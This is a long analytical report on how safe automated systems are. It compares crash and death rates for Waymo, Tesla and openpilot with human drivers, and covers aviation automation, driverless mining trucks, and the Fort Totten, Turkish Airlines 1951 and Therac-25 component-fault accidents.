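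The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. They had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). This 68 percent reduction is smaller than Waymo's figure of 82 percent for injury crashes. The institute probably counted a broader set of crashes, since its rate for Waymo is about twice Waymo's own rate for injuries.

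Insurance claims come closer to measuring fault. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo of liability claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. Their rate of bodily-injury claims was 92 percent lower than that of human drivers in general and 90 percent lower than that of people driving the newest cars. Having newer cars therefore doesn't explain most of Waymo's advantage.

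### Fatal crashes involving driverless cars

At least two people have died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo, and in both cases someone else ran into it.

- San Francisco, January 2025: a speeding driver hit a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo. The person who died was in another car.
- Tempe, Arizona, September 2025: a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that had stopped for a pedestrian. Another car then struck the motorcyclist and drove away.

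An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, but that death belongs in a different group because the car had a safety driver who was supposed to be watching the road.

The list for Waymo can't be missing many fatal crashes. Waymo's three crashes with serious injury or death through June 2026 should include every fatal crash in which another road user or object touched its car, unless the police report was unavailable. They would not include a fatal crash that a Waymo contributed to without contact. By city, the three work out to one in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, and two in San Francisco.

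Neither death seems to have resulted from a mistake by the Waymo. This fits the company's record in less severe crashes. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was one in which a wheel came off.

Waymo's death count shouldn't be reduced to zero by excluding crashes in which its cars were blameless, because the human baseline includes blameless drivers too, such as the others waiting at that light in San Francisco. A fair comparison would have to leave out such cases on both sides, and the national death rate doesn't separate them.

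### What 271 million miles can show about deaths

At the 2025 national rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths. Two deaths is too close to that to be evidence of a lower rate, because a group of drivers with exactly the national rate would have two or fewer over that distance 42 percent of the time.

Even a perfect record would barely have been enough. By the rule of three, no deaths in 271.3 million miles gives an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million, almost exactly the human rate. Each death raises the bound and the number of miles needed to get it back below 1.10:

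| Deaths | Upper bound after 271.3 million miles, per 100 million | Miles needed for a bound of 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 273 million |
| 1 | 1.7 | 431 million |
| 2 | 2.3 | 572 million |
| 3 | 2.9 | 705 million |

These figures are somewhat unfair to Waymo, because the national rate divides deaths by the mileage of all vehicles, while Waymo's count includes any fatal crash that one of its cars is in, the same problem as with the two drivers who hit each other. If fatal crashes involved 1.8 vehicles each, like crashes in general, human drivers covering Waymo's distance would be in crashes that caused about 5.4 deaths instead of three. The true number is probably lower, since many fatal crashes involve a single vehicle. But even if 5.4 deaths were expected, two or fewer would happen by chance about 9 percent of the time, which is above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

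Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND anticipated this problem in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes their conclusion that driverless cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability.

The low end of that range comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the human rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles to give 273 million miles. Measuring a death rate to within 20 percent, with 95 percent confidence, requires far more driving. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is its square root, so the relative margin of error is about 1.96/√n, where n is the number of deaths. A 20 percent margin therefore requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.7 billion miles. Cars that are five times safer would have to drive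 44 billion miles to reach the same number.

Showing that driverless cars are slightly safer than human drivers is also hard. If their true death rate were 20 percent below the human rate, a test would need more than 10 billion miles of driving to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Larger differences could be detected with fewer miles.

Kalra and Paddock thought existing fleets would take tens or hundreds of years to cover such distances. This was too pessimistic for the shortest of these distances, which Waymo has nearly reached ten years later. Based on Quartz's figure of over 220 million miles through March 2026, Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles in the next three months. At that pace, it would pass 572 million around the end of 2027, but each further death would raise that target by about 135 million miles.

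But Kalra and Paddock mainly argued that a company could not prove its cars safe by driving them before it sold the service to the public, and they have been right so far, since Waymo accumulated these miles largely by carrying passengers. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) similarly concluded that Waymo had driven too little to claim an improvement in fatal accidents. Waymo has driven much further since then, but the conclusion still holds.

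### Whether injuries can stand in for deaths

If deaths are too rare to compare, they can be inferred from injuries, because fatal and serious crashes have many of the same causes. Waymo has far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. It also has far fewer crashes that injure people outside the car, including 93 percent fewer that injure pedestrians. These reductions have probably saved some lives.

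Still, the 95 percent reduction in serious crashes probably shouldn't be applied directly to deaths. For human drivers, the national death rate suggests that between one in 20 and one in 10 serious crashes are fatal. If both known deaths are among Waymo's three serious crashes, its share is two in three. Three crashes are far too few to estimate a proportion, but the share could plausibly be high because a car that rarely causes serious crashes is mostly involved in those that other people cause. Careful driving doesn't stop a speeding driver from hitting a line of stationary vehicles.

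A lower injury rate on city streets is weak evidence about crashes at freeway speed. Waymo also keeps changing its software, so the total combines miles from many versions, and the newest has driven only some of them.

Waymo's cars seem much less likely than human drivers to be in a crash that injures someone, and probably less likely to be in one that kills someone. The claim about injuries has strong statistical support, but the claim about deaths is inferred from injuries, and the size of the reduction in deaths is unknown.

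That reading applies only to Waymo. On Waymo's page, IIHS's chief research officer praises the company for publishing detailed crash and mileage data and hopes other companies will follow.

### Partial automation: the counts

For partly automated cars, there are more deaths to count and less to divide them by. The main published counts come from different NHTSA inquiries:

- The agency's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot examined 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023, in which 29 people died, as The Verge reported in 2024. In some of them, another vehicle struck the Tesla.
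- NHTSA has opened 46 special crash investigations into Tesla's driver-assistance systems in the past decade, and more than a dozen of those crashes were fatal, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026), a Reuters story, puts the number of deaths at about two dozen.
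- In September 2026, the agency opened an inquiry into openpilot, a driver-assistance program from the company Comma AI, after five crashes that killed three people.

The first two counts cover overlapping years and the same manufacturer, so adding them would count some deaths twice. Neither count is complete. NHTSA chooses which special investigations to open, and it opens more than 100 a year into new technologies and other possible safety problems.

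Openpilot is unusual because owners install it themselves, using a device they buy from Comma AI. It steers and controls speed while they watch the road. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the investigation covers an estimated 30,000 devices. In all five crashes, the car hit a stopped or slow vehicle in its own lane. NHTSA has confirmed that the system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", so it may not have been on in all five.

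In one of the fatal crashes, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its lights flashing. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. The device was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by outside programmers, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026). If investigators counted FrogPilot as a separate product, openpilot's death count would fall from three to one.

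### How one investigation changes the count

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 miles per hour and crashed through the brick wall of a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in her front room. The driver told police he had been using the car's automated driving system. NHTSA opened a special investigation within days.

A Tesla executive replied that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Tesla had the car's data, but it also had an interest in blaming the driver, just as the driver had an interest in blaming the car. According to *Preliminary NTSB findings* (McClenagan, 2026), the NTSB's preliminary report, issued on July 15, found that the driver had overridden the system with the accelerator, as county investigators had also found.

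Whether Avila's death should be counted now depends on what the statistic is meant to measure. The crash probably still meets NHTSA's definition of a reportable crash, which requires only that the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds beforehand, and it remains one of the 46 special investigations. But the death doesn't belong in a count of people killed while a car was controlling its own speed, and it is weak evidence that the software causes deaths. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

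The NTSB does not investigate most crashes. Without an NTSB investigation, if county investigators had believed the driver, the public record would have consisted of his account and Tesla's denial. Only a dozen or so fatal crashes are under special investigation, so a few mistaken accounts could change the total noticeably.

### Why there is no sound death rate

Crash counts can be too high, as the Katy crash shows, but they can also be too low because manufacturers don't find out about all of their crashes. In 2024, a Ford driving in hands-free mode was involved in a fatal crash in San Antonio, and the company learned of it two weeks later from a social media post. It learned of another in Philadelphia after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted it, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

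Ford's cars sent data to the company, but not direct signs of a crash, such as an air bag going off. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) also found that manufacturers differed in how many crashes they reported and where they got their information. It concluded that NHTSA's data on these crashes are "likely not comprehensive". The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require new cars with partial automation to notify the manufacturer automatically after a reportable crash.

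Even the public data is incomplete. NHTSA lists five crash reports in the openpilot inquiry, but Lambert found only four of them in the agency's released data.

Missing mileage is a bigger problem, because without it three deaths could mean a rate well above or well below the national one. At the national rate, one would expect three deaths in about 273 million miles. That is 9,100 miles for each of 30,000 openpilot devices, a distance many Americans drive in less than a year. Three deaths would be about three times the national rate if the average device has steered for 3,000 miles, but less than a third of it if the average is 30,000 miles.

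Knowing the total mileage would not be enough either, because people use these systems mostly on freeways. Freeways have no intersections, oncoming traffic or crosswalks, and fewer people die on them per mile driven than on other roads. If the freeway death rate were half the national average, a system that had no effect on safety would seem to halve deaths compared with that average. Drivers may also switch the system off in heavy rain or roadworks, so those more dangerous miles would count as human driving.

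A fair death rate would require the miles driven with the system on, separated by type of road, and a human benchmark for the same roads and similar cars. It would also require a rule for crashes where the driver takes over just before impact. Excluding them all would make a system look safer whenever it hands a dangerous situation back to the driver, but counting them all would blame the system for what drivers like the one in Katy did.

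## Death rates in aircraft and mines as automation spread

Airlines log every flight, so aviation has the exposure data that is missing for partly automated cars, and its records predate most of the automation. Mining data are patchier. Companies have compared their mines before and after driverless trucks replaced human drivers, but mostly by incidents and near misses instead of deaths.

### Fatal accidents by generation of airliner

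Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts passenger and cargo jets into four generations by cockpit technology. It gives each generation's fatal accident rate as a ten-year average, only for years when that generation makes more than a million flights.

| Generation | In service from | New automation | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
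| 1: early jets | 1952 | Simple autopilots | 2.45 | about 1981 |
| 2: integrated-autopilot jets | 1964 | Better autopilots, automatic throttles | 1.11 | about 2008 |
| 3: glass-cockpit jets | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4: fly-by-wire jets | 1988 | Computers between the pilot and the control surfaces | 0.04 | 2025 |

The rate falls by 98 percent from the top of the table to the bottom. A flight management computer stores the route and can guide the aircraft along it. In a fly-by-wire jet, the pilot's controls send electronic signals to computers, which can keep the aircraft within safe limits even when the pilot's inputs would otherwise take it beyond them. Airbus calls this flight envelope protection.

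These rates measure fatal accidents rather than deaths, so a crash that kills one person on the ground counts as much as one that kills everyone on board. Airbus and Boeing each count three fatal accidents in 2025. Both leave out the deadliest, an Air India crash that killed 260 people in June, because its cause was still unclassified when they published. IATA, the airlines' trade association, includes it and covers more flights. IATA counted eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths in 38.7 million flights, according to New Mobility News' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026). That is 0.21 fatal accidents per million flights, more than twice the 0.09 Airbus gives for the year.

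### Why automation can't take all the credit

The figures for the two oldest generations end decades before the others, and much besides the cockpit changed in between. Engines became more reliable and air traffic control improved. Airbus credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology. In the 1980s, for example, airlines adopted crew resource management, which trains crews to work together, as standard practice. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) notes that fatal accident rates fell sharply in the first decade of the jet age, when autopilots were still simple.

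Some of the most useful devices only warn the crew. A terrain warning system alerts pilots who are about to hit the ground, and a collision warning system tells them to climb or descend. Accidents in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground or water were 87 percent less frequent in glass-cockpit jets than in the previous generation, which Airbus attributes to terrain warnings and better navigation displays. These devices monitor for danger and leave the pilots to act, whereas partial driving automation operates the car and relies on the driver to monitor it.

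Glass-cockpit and fly-by-wire jets make a fairer comparison, because their rates of 0.14 and 0.04 cover the same ten years. But the aircraft differ in age and use. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved glass-cockpit jets. One collided with an Army helicopter near Washington. Another, a 32-year-old cargo plane, veered off a runway in Hong Kong and hit a ground vehicle. The third, a 34-year-old cargo plane, lost an engine from its wing during takeoff in Kentucky, a failure that more cockpit automation would not have prevented.

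The comparison also depends on how Airbus classifies aircraft, and Airbus jets make 79 percent of fly-by-wire flights. Airbus counts the Boeing 737 MAX as a glass-cockpit jet, although automated flight-control software contributed to that model's two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. Each of the two generations made very roughly 150 million flights in the ten years, so one crash changes a rate by about 0.007. Moving the two MAX crashes to the fly-by-wire group and adding the Air India crash, which also involved a fly-by-wire jet, would make the rates about 0.13 for glass-cockpit jets and 0.06 for fly-by-wire jets. The gap would then be a factor of about two instead of more than three.

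New aircraft also can't explain all of the recent improvement. Boeing reports a 60 percent fall in the fatal accident rate between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025. If airlines had flown only glass-cockpit jets in the first decade and then switched to the 2025 mix, in which fly-by-wire jets make 59 percent of flights, fatal accidents per flight would have fallen by 42 percent at the rates in the table. The real change in the mix was smaller because many fly-by-wire jets were already in service, although airlines also retired some much older aircraft. A good part of the improvement therefore probably came from flying the same generations of aircraft more safely.

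The best evidence that automation itself saved lives concerns loss of control in flight, the type of accident that envelope protection is meant to prevent. Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* gives a fatal loss-of-control rate 91 percent lower for fly-by-wire jets than for glass-cockpit jets. Fly-by-wire jets had no such accidents in the last decade, though Air France 447, a fly-by-wire Airbus, was lost earlier, in 2009. By the rule of three, no accidents in about 150 million flights gives an upper bound of 0.02 accidents per million flights.

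### Driverless trucks in mines

Haul trucks in open-pit mines can carry 300 tonnes of rock. Driverless ones follow set courses by GPS and use lasers and radar to detect obstacles. Any other vehicle that enters their zone must carry GPS equipment, and the control system surrounds it with a virtual bubble. A truck that gets too close to the bubble slows down or stops. A screen in the other vehicle shows "permission lines", the routes the trucks are about to take. Rio Tinto runs its trucks in Western Australia from Perth, about 1,500 kilometers away, with one controller for about every 25 trucks, according to BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*.

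Mines worldwide had 1,070 of these trucks in 2022, 706 of them in Australia, according to *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, a University of Queensland review (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024). The BBC put the number at more than 2,000 about two years later. Much of the growth since then has been in China. *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines before they do* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the Chinese company CiDi had more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 sites, mostly in China, in July 2026. Komatsu, a Japanese manufacturer, has commissioned more than 1,000 very large trucks, according to Rollins in the mining publication Skillings.

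At Jimblebar, a BHP iron ore mine in Western Australia, the rate of haul truck incidents fell by more than 90 percent over four years that spanned the arrival of driverless trucks, according to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues. But the study they cite for this, *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022), found that driverless trucks averaged only 11 percent fewer incidents per million hours than trucks with drivers from the 2014 to the 2018 financial year (866 compared with 968).

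The mine began operating only in 2013, so both figures could be right if incidents with both kinds of truck became rarer as it became established. They could also be right if the driverless trucks had many incidents at first and few later. The averages don't show which happened, so it isn't safe to credit the driverless trucks with the whole 90 percent. Pascoe and colleagues also found that the most common hazard was driver awareness for trucks with drivers and road conditions for driverless ones.

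Two company comparisons favor driverless trucks more clearly. BHP says its Jimblebar mine had 75 percent fewer collision incidents than its mines without driverless trucks, according to AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents*. Rio Tinto has reported about one-tenth as many near-collisions at its driverless sites as at its others. The true gap could be even wider, because human drivers may not report every near-collision, while a control system can record them automatically. But part of the gap may come from keeping people and other vehicles away from the trucks, which would also make human-driven trucks safer.

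### Haul truck deaths, with and without drivers

Regulators do not appear to have attributed any death to a driverless haul truck, but they do not appear to have confirmed that there have been none. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues mention a death only as a plausible outcome. Caterpillar, the manufacturer, says its fleet of more than 550 driverless trucks has driven 90 million miles without causing an injury serious enough for a worker to need time off, according to the trade site Open Autonomy.

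In July 2026, a large truck reversed over a light vehicle at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland, killing one worker and critically injuring another. Xinhua's *1 worker dead, 1 seriously injured after vehicle crushed* (2026) doesn't say whether the truck had a driver, so it's unclear whether the death belongs in the count.

*Analysis of U.S. Surface Mining Haul-Truck-Related Fatalities* (Homer, Bickson and colleagues, 2022) found 54 fatal accidents involving trucks with drivers between January 2005 and June 2021, or about three a year.

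| What happened | Fatal accidents | Who died |
|---|---|---|
| The truck broke through or went over a berm, a protective bank of earth | 21 | People in the truck |
| The truck went over an edge while dumping its load | 12 | The driver |
| The truck hit or crushed a person or vehicle | 13 | Mostly people outside the truck |
| Other, such as falls, fires and repair accidents | 8 | Mostly people working on or near the truck |

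In 33 of the 54 accidents (61 percent), the truck left the road or the dump and killed someone inside it. A truck with nobody on board can't kill anyone this way, even if it still crashes. Automation also removes some causes of accidents, such as driver impairment, which was a factor in six of the 21 berm accidents.

These accidents still happen. In October 2025, a driver died when his truck went over a berm into a water-filled pit, according to MSHA's *October 28, 2025 Fatality* (2025). The death of a driver in a collision between two haul trucks in July 2026 was the 16th US mine death of the year, according to MSHA's *Fatality Alert* (2026).

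It is less clear that automation would have prevented the other 21 accidents. A driverless truck can still run over a parked pickup, and mechanics still have to work under driverless trucks. Three people in the US study died in falls from places such as ladders and decks.

Even a record with no deaths would not yet show much about the death rate of driverless haul trucks. Interpolating between published fleet counts gives roughly 10,000 truck-years of driverless hauling by the end of 2025. If nobody died, the upper bound on the death rate is 3 per 10,000 truck-years. For illustration, a fleet of 10,000 haul trucks at US surface mines would mean 3.3 fatal accidents per 10,000 truck-years, slightly above that bound. A fleet of 30,000 would mean 1.1, and the driverless record would be too short to show an improvement.

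### What goes wrong with driverless trucks

Western Australia's mine regulator publishes short summaries of incidents to alert the industry. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed 53 of them from January 2010 to May 2021, all involving driverless haul trucks. In 18, a vehicle with a driver got in a truck's way and made it brake, and seven of these ended in a collision. In another 10, a truck lost traction on a wet road. The rest were more varied and included a lightning strike on one truck and an incident in which another drove up onto a bank of earth 15 seconds after a worker on board accidentally switched it to manual mode.

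Calculating a rate from these numbers would require the trucks' working hours. Seven in 18 also probably overstates how often such conflicts end in a collision, since a truck that brakes in time may never appear in a summary.

The wet-road incidents are mostly specification errors. Mines spray their roads to keep dust down, and the trucks could not detect when a road had become slippery. In 2017, one truck slid on a ramp that was probably too wet and left its programmed path. It braked hard, which may be the wrong response to a skid, and stopped against a bank of earth. Engineers found that the truck had operated as designed.

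Controllers can slow the trucks in bad weather, but they depend on people in the mine to report road conditions. In March 2019, an empty truck at Jimblebar slid into the path of a loaded one during a sudden storm, though nobody was hurt. BHP told the regulator that it had not applied its speed restrictions because the weather changed so quickly, according to the trade publication ATN. The accident therefore involved a handoff failure as well as the specification error.

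People can also come to trust the trucks too much. In one incident, a light vehicle drove through a junction less than 10 meters in front of a turning truck, which had braked for it. The light vehicle's driver didn't stop or report the incident. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect the driver was relying on the truck to stop, and warn that doing the same on a slippery road could be fatal.

### A junction that existed only in the control system

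The best-documented collision, between a driverless truck and a water cart driven by a person, happened on a night shift in August 2014. A controller directed the truck to turn right at a junction and loop around to stop under an excavator's bucket. The water cart was coming the other way. The junction and the loop existed in the control system, but the mine had not signposted or marked them on the ground.

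The cart's driver didn't know that the truck was about to turn. When he realized, he tried to get out of the way. The truck detected the cart in its path but was traveling at about 40 kilometers per hour and could not stop in time. The driver had minor injuries, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*.

WorkSafe WA, the state's safety regulator, faults the mine's process for planning roads and assigning them in the control system, which let a controller use a junction that drivers could not see. It does not list a broken part among the causes. The truck followed its map correctly, but the map did not match what the cart's driver could see, so this was mainly a specification error in the wider system of trucks, maps and roads.

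The cart's driver had a screen for monitoring the truck's path, so there may also have been a handoff failure. But the screen was the only warning of the turn, and he had to watch it while driving in the dark. Other drivers have misread these screens or looked at them for too long. In one near miss, a driver became so absorbed in the screen between the front seats that he lost track of the road. Signs at the junction would have warned the cart's driver without making him look away from the road.

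### Trucks that drove off as workers boarded them

In December 2019, a trailer that provided wireless coverage at another mine failed, and two driverless trucks stopped. Staff thought the trucks had lost their connection and could not restart on their own, so they sent two workers to drive the trucks away.

But the trucks were still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact, and the control system had put a safety bubble around those vehicles. Staff, who also believed the trucks could not move, then began to deactivate those vehicles. When they deactivated the last one, the bubble disappeared, and the trucks resumed their last command as the workers were about to board them.

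Each truck sounded its horn twice and drove forward. One worker got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way as the second truck went past. Nobody was hurt, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*.

This closely resembles entering a robot cell while it is live, because dealing with the stoppage restarted the machines. The trucks were in "exception mode", which allowed them to restart, rather than "suspended mode", which would have made them safe to approach. Lights on the trucks showed the mode, but the workers didn't check them. The trucks also had no way to detect someone climbing aboard.

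Other trucks have restarted in similar ways. At the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, an excavator operator left his cab after a communications failure. The connection came back as he was returning, and a driverless truck reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt, and the state's chief inspector of coal mines said the equipment had no defects, according to *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* in Australia's Mining Monthly. In February 2019, a truck at Christmas Creek in Western Australia also stopped when its connection failed, then reversed into a parked truck after the connection returned. Both collisions would probably have been prevented if someone had been required to check the area before each truck restarted.

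### More recent accidents

Driverless trains can put workers in similar danger. In May 2024, one of Rio Tinto's trains ran into the back of a broken-down train in Western Australia while workers were repairing the front end. They got out of the way before it hit, the BBC reports. AMSJ's *Two driverless heavy vehicles crash within weeks* reports that the national rail regulator planned to investigate.

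In 2025, a union at BHP's Escondida mine in Chile, the world's largest copper mine, said that a driverless truck had collided with a mechanical shovel on August 25 and that another had overturned the week before. The union didn't report any injuries. BHP replied that one of the incidents had happened in March and that the collision had not put anyone in danger, according to Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues, in *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*.

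In July of that year, BHP had announced that 33 trucks and eight drills in one part of the mine were fully autonomous. The company says that nobody is exposed to danger while the trucks move material in the pit. The union's leader disputes this, because workers still enter the area for jobs such as road maintenance.

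## Component faults: when a part or a piece of code fails

In most of the robot and mining accidents above, nothing had broken. Engineers try to design machines to stop when a part breaks, as driverless mine trucks do when they lose their wireless link. A component fault usually kills someone only when other things go wrong too. Three well-documented cases show what else goes wrong: a subway collision in Washington, an airliner crash near Amsterdam and a series of radiation overdoses in the United States and Canada.

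### From a fault to a death

A death caused by a component fault usually involves four steps. First, a part or a piece of code fails. Second, no person or automatic check detects the failure. Third, the machine acts on the resulting false reading. Fourth, no independent barrier, such as a mechanical stop or a person with time to react, prevents the harm.

A plausible wrong reading is more dangerous than no reading. A machine can easily detect a dead sensor and stop, but it may treat a wrong number in the normal format like any other reading.

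The usual protection is redundancy, which means giving the same job to more than one part. Suppose a machine has two sensors that each fail on average once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in any given hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million.

A second sensor is much less useful if it shares a flaw with the first. When one flaw makes many copies of a system fail in the same way, the result is called a common-mode failure. If the shared flaw causes every failure, both sensors fail together once in 10,000 hours, and the second adds no protection. Even if it causes only 1 percent of failures, the machine loses both sensors about once in a million hours, 100 times as often as with independent sensors.

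The figure of 100 million also assumes that someone finds and replaces a failed sensor within the hour. If technicians test the sensors only every 1,000 hours, each has a 9.5 percent chance of failing between tests. The chance that both fail in that interval is 0.9 percent, which works out to about once in 110,000 hours.

| Two sensors that each fail once in 10,000 hours | Average time between losses of both |
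|---|---|
| Independent, tested every hour | 100 million hours |
| 1 percent of failures shared, tested every hour | 1 million hours |
| Independent, tested every 1,000 hours | 110,000 hours |
| All failures shared | 10,000 hours |

Redundancy also works only if the machine compares the sensors' readings. If two sensors disagree, the machine can detect a fault but can't tell which sensor is wrong. A third sensor lets it use the majority reading.

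### The Fort Totten collision

On June 22, 2009, a Washington Metro train running in automatic mode hit the back of another that had stopped near Fort Totten station. The crash killed nine people, including the moving train's operator. NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) found that the control system had stopped detecting the train ahead.

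The system detected trains with track circuits. A transmitter at one end of each section of track sent a signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. A train's wheels diverted the signal, so a missing signal meant that the section was occupied. This was meant to be fail-safe, because if a transmitter failed, the signal would also disappear and the system would keep trains out of an empty section.

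But the design did not protect against false signals. Some transmitters' amplifiers produced unwanted bursts, which traveled through the metal equipment rack to the receiver and looked like the real signal. On June 17, a crew replaced a part of the Fort Totten circuit and raised the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 percent to get it working. The new setting was within the normal range, but it made the bursts strong enough for the circuit to report the track as empty.

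Over the next five days, the circuit failed to detect almost every train. An undetected train received no speed command, which made it slow down, but most trains had enough momentum to coast into the next section, where the system detected them again. The train on June 22 entered at only about 25 miles per hour because of traffic ahead, and it stopped inside the faulty section. The system then sent the train behind it a command to go 55 miles per hour. The operator of that train pressed the emergency brake, but a curve and a fence had hidden the stopped train until it was too late to avoid a collision.

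There had been several chances to find the fault. The crew noticed the circuit flickering between "occupied" and "vacant" and reported it, but nobody acted on the work order. The control center's software also raised alarms, but it raised about 8,000 track circuit alarms a week across the system and automatically deleted any that nobody responded to within a minute. The NTSB concluded that controllers could not have been expected to foresee the collision.

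Metro had also had a warning in 2005, when a track circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect two stopped trains. The operators behind them braked by hand and stopped about 50 and 20 feet short of them. Metro responded with a better test, in which technicians placed a simulated axle in the middle of a section as well as at the end. None of the technicians investigators interviewed after Fort Totten knew about it. The NTSB therefore included both the failed modules and Metro's failure to use this test throughout the system in its probable cause.

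Metro had no independent backup for locating trains. The control center's displays relied on the same circuits, and the software that set train speeds did not use data on where trains had been a moment earlier. The system could therefore lose a train's location in the middle of the line and not stop the train behind it. Metro was already recording the data needed to catch this, but it wasn't checking them in real time.

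When Metro tested 1,482 circuits after the crash, it found 82 more in which unwanted bursts reached the receiver. In eight of those, the bursts were strong enough to need correction. The old modules from Rosslyn had the same problem, and records show that the circuit there had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least 1988.

Fort Totten counts as a component fault because the modules failed to detect trains, the job they were designed for. The failure explains why the train disappeared from the system, but not why the circuit wasn't fixed until after a fatal crash.

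### Turkish Airlines 1951

On February 25, 2009, a Boeing 737-800 crashed into a field 1.5 kilometers short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots.

The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing a signal off the ground. During the approach, the left one read -8 feet while the aircraft was at about 2,000 feet. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the altimeter's computer labeled this reading as usable. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, normally used the left altimeter and would switch to the right one only if the left reported an error, so it kept using the left one.

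The autothrottle reduces power to idle for touchdown below 27 feet. It did so here while the aircraft was still far above the ground. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which was correct, and kept raising the nose to hold the aircraft on its path to the runway. The aircraft had slowed from the selected 144 knots to 107 when a stall warning went off at about 460 feet.

The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the captain then took over the controls, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the throttles back. The engines were not set to full power until nine seconds after the warning, and by then the aircraft had stalled too low to recover. Simulator tests showed that applying full power immediately would have saved it.

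Investigators never found a single cause for the false reading. The altimeter's manufacturer suggested that the signal might have gone from the transmitting side to the receiving side without bouncing off the ground. If so, the fault resembled the one at Fort Totten, where a signal also reached its receiver by an unintended path.

The aircraft lacked a safeguard that compared the readings of its two altimeters. From 2006, Boeing delivered new 737s with software that would cut the power in this way only if the two readings were within 20 feet of each other. The software was not compatible with about 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, and later tests showed that it couldn't prevent every mistaken power cut. A simpler check that rejected readings below about -6 feet might also have helped, since an altimeter on a 737 should never show less than that, even on the ground.

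The aircraft had a history of this fault. Its data showed 148 false heights in 1,143 flights over ten months, but maintenance records list only 16 reported altimeter faults over a slightly longer period. Boeing estimated that false heights occurred without a warning 456 times in 2008 across its whole fleet of newer 737s. Either this aircraft had false heights unusually often, or the estimate was much too low.

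In 2004, Boeing reviewed two cases in which a false height reading made the autothrottle cut power too early, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It decided this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to step in. In effect, Boeing was relying on the crew as the independent barrier. But the manuals didn't tell pilots that a faulty left altimeter could affect the autothrottle, and this crew was busy with a late landing checklist.

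A component fault is a poor explanation by itself. The altimeter failed, but the autothrottle responded as its engineers had designed it to, so a specification error also contributed to the crash. The Dutch Safety Board calls that design unsafe. There was a handoff failure too, because the pilots were supposed to watch the speed and take over. A single faulty sensor also triggered the software in the 737 MAX crashes, but the main problem there was design.

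### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Hospitals installed 11 of the machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

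The machine could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays. X-ray treatment required about 100 times as much beam current because a metal target and a filter between the beam and the patient absorbed most of the energy. A computer rotated a turntable to put the right equipment in the beam's path. If the high-current beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient got a huge dose.

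AECL's earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and separate protective circuits to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead.

The best-documented overdoses happened in Tyler, Texas. In March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She quickly corrected the letter and pressed return to keep the other entries. The screen showed that the settings were verified, so she started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals didn't explain.

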